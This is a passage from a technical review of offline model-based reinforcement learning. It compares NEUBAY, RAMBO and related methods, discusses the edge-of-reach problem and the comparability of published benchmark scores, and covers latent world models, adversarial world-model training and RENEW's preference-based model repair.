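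Pessimism helps a lot on some datasets, which the averages don't show. On Hopper's medium data, the best penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. RAMBO's adversary also nearly doubled the score there, so pessimism helped two quite different methods on this dataset, which comes from a single policy. On the more varied medium-replay data for Hopper, NEUBAY scored 110.6 with no penalty. Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of the seven with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only three of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Walker2d seems to need little pessimism under either approach, since NEUBAY did well there without a penalty and RAMBO mostly did best without its adversary.

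The slot-machine argument explains only part of this. Removing the agent's memory lowered the D4RL average only from 80.1 to 75.8 and slightly raised the NeoRL average. Adapting during deployment therefore contributes little on these robots, although removing memory cut the AntMaze score from 43.2 to 1.3. Adapting also means trying uncertain actions in the real environment, which a hospital may not allow. The paper suggests restoring penalties where safety is critical.

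### The edge-of-reach problem

Most of NEUBAY's success on the robots comes from its long rollouts. The explanation builds on what Sims and colleagues (2024) called the edge-of-reach problem, which can make policies fail even when the model is perfect.

In a five-step rollout, the critic learns the value of the fifth state partly from its own estimate for the sixth, where the rollout stops. Some states appear only in that last position, so the critic never corrects its estimates for them, and the policy learns to reach the ones the critic overestimates.

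The error can also compound, because the same network estimates the values of both the starting and final states. Suppose the critic overestimates the final state's value by 1 point more than the starting state's. The overestimate at the start is γᴴ times the one at the end, where H is the rollout length, so the overestimate at the end settles at 1/(1 − γᴴ). With γ = 0.99, this is about 20 points for five-step rollouts, 1.6 for 100 steps and 1.01 for 500. The error is smaller for long rollouts because predicted rewards replace most of the critic's estimate.

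NEUBAY's results fit this account. Stopping rollouts at progressively lower levels of disagreement reduced the D4RL average from 80.1 to 69.6, then 45.1, then 22.5, while the critic's estimates rose far above the actual returns. If errors in the predicted states were the main problem, stopping earlier should have helped. NEUBAY did not retune the other settings for shorter rollouts, which may exaggerate the fall but probably doesn't explain all of it.

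RAMBO uses rollouts of two or five steps, so it is exposed to the edge-of-reach problem. Its adversary makes high-valued next states less likely, which lowers the critic's targets whether the overestimation comes from the model or the critic. A higher score with the adversary therefore doesn't establish that model errors caused the lower score without it.

Truncated rollouts cannot explain every failure. Singh's policies were trained on 100-step rollouts, but the simulators got the motion wrong and almost never predicted the falls that later happened in every test episode.

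### How far published scores can be compared

Different papers report very different scores for the same method. These are totals over the same 12 D4RL locomotion datasets:

| Method | In Rigter and colleagues | In Qiao and colleagues | In the NEUBAY paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 767.4 | 709.1 | 739.7 |
| COMBO | 769.7 | not listed | 802.0 |
| RAMBO | 826.2 | 804.1 | 826.2 |
| MOBILE | not listed | 857.7 | 959.5 |

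The two totals for MOBILE differ by 102 points, or 8.5 per dataset. ROMI's 953.5 is far above the lower total but slightly below the higher one. The NEUBAY paper also gives MOPO 844.0, so by its figures the simple penalty from 2020 scores slightly higher than RAMBO.

Copying scores from other papers also introduces errors. The NEUBAY paper swaps RAMBO's medium and medium-replay scores. This does not change RAMBO's total, but it makes six of the paper's comparisons with RAMBO wrong.

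NEUBAY tunes two settings for each dataset using tests in the real simulator. RAMBO and ROMI also tune their settings this way, but the number of options varies from paper to paper. Results also vary widely between runs. NEUBAY's record of 106.4 on Walker2d's medium data, compared with the previous best of 95.5, has a standard deviation of 23.0 over six runs, so its standard error is about 9.4.

Differences in training length can also affect comparisons. Singh found that the ANYmal model's training length was given as 500 iterations in the released configuration, 2,500 in the paper and 5,000 in the released model's label. In Singh's own runs, training for 10,000 iterations instead of 2,500 cut the prediction error after 100 steps from 0.251 to 0.181. A comparison may not be fair even when the number of policy updates is equal. RAMBO makes two million updates, as does NEUBAY on HalfCheetah's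 medium-expert data, but RAMBO starts from seven networks and NEUBAY from 100.

A lead of two or three points per dataset between methods from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better. Much better evidence comes from experiments that change one component within the same code, such as NEUBAY's penalty test or RRPI's replacement of the worst ensemble member with a random one.

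### Models that learn from images

A robot may receive camera images instead of joint angles and speeds. Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state. It then trains its policy on rollouts of predicted latent states.

Disagreement between networks can understate the error in such models. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-type agents on four simulated tasks, including a hopper and a walker. They ran 50-step latent rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, repeated the actions in the real simulator, and compared the body positions. From unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon dropped to the level for familiar states, while the position errors kept growing.

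The probable cause is that latent rollouts drift back towards situations that are common in the training data. If a robot starts in a strange posture, the model may soon predict normal running, although the real robot has fallen. The networks agree because they were all trained on normal running. In an ordinary model of HalfCheetah's joint positions and speeds, an unusual start instead led to unstable predictions and high disagreement. Berger and colleagues treat the drift as an observation, not an established mechanism, because the evidence for it comes from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts.

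The familiar situations also tend to have high rewards, and the latent rollouts consistently overestimated reward. An uncertainty penalty would then shrink while the overestimate remained. Taking the worst member of an ensemble would also help little, because the members predict the same wrong future. An adversary that directly lowers value does not depend on disagreement between members, but RAMBO and RMBPO were both tested on joint positions and speeds, not on images.

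Camera images may also be corrupted, which is a separate danger. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated tasks with slightly altered images. Alterations designed to mislead the agents did much more damage than random noise of the same size. These alterations did more harm in the first half of an episode than in the second, probably because the agent's memory carries early errors forward.

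The original Dreamer had the best average scores on clean images, but a variant called R2-Dreamer was the most robust on both groups of tasks. Compressing or smoothing the images recovered some of the lost performance, but less when the alterations were designed to account for this defence. Zhang and colleagues tested faulty observations and left the environment's dynamics unchanged, so their results do not measure protection against model error or environment change.

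### Training against prediction error

An adversary can also make a model more accurate where a planner is likely to exploit it. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studies planners that start with a random sequence of actions and adjust it by gradient descent until the model predicts that the robot reaches its goal. These planners heavily exploit the model's errors. In one maze task, the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking while the real distance did not.

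Their remedy, adversarial world modelling, trains the model f on slightly altered inputs:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\ a+\delta_a)-z'\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here z is the latent state, a is the action and z′ is the recorded next latent state. The adversary finds the small changes δ that most increase the prediction error, and the model is trained to predict the recorded outcome despite these changes. Unlike RAMBO's adversary, this one does not use the policy's value. Training therefore makes the model smoother rather than more pessimistic, which leaves fewer spurious local minima where gradient descent can get stuck.

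Each number below is the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The search-based planner tries many action sequences and keeps the best, without using gradients:

| Task | Gradient planner, ordinary model | Gradient planner, adversarial training | Search-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Point maze | 68 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | 76 | 66 |

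The gradient planner also took about a tenth as long as the search-based planner. In the point maze, the search-based planner's predicted and real distances were almost the same, even with the ordinary model. How much a model's errors matter therefore depends on the optimisation method as well as the model.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried the standard remedy for exploitation, running the planner's action sequences in the real simulator and adding the true outcomes to the training data. Success did not change on the block and wall tasks, and rose only to 88% in the point maze. Adding data where the planner goes wrong may therefore not be enough if the model remains uneven between those points.

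Smoothing makes the model less sensitive to small differences between actions, even though a changed action usually does have a different outcome. Performance can fall when the permitted changes are too large. These experiments also do not test whether smoothing protects a policy that trains in the model for millions of steps.

### Repairing the model with human judgement

A person who could not control a robot may still notice when a predicted motion is impossible. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this in RENEW, which corrects a trained model with comparisons between imagined transitions. Someone sees two predictions and chooses the more physically plausible one. The model then learns to give the chosen prediction σ⁰ a higher log-probability ℓ than the rejected one σ¹, by fitting

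$$P(\sigma^0 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

A person comparing the model's rollouts has to be asked which is more realistic rather than which does better at the task. If an imagined agent reaches the end of a maze by passing through a wall, a person judging success may prefer that rollout and reinforce the model's error.

Each comparison carries little information. Learning a model from scratch took about a million of them to match 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions, which is nearly 1,400 hours of work at five seconds each. RENEW needs fewer comparisons because it starts from a trained model and selects mostly states where an ensemble's predictions differ. On ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons, or a little over two hours at the same pace, raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. Comparisons from randomly chosen states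 raised it to 93.2%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the trained model, while random selection made it worse.

In these experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics supplied every answer without error. Human judges would be slower and less consistent. The tests also measured prediction accuracy and disagreement, not the real return of a policy trained in the repaired model. Singh's results suggest that this difference matters. Singh adjusted the released ANYmal model with data from the test physics and examined 18 versions. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk.
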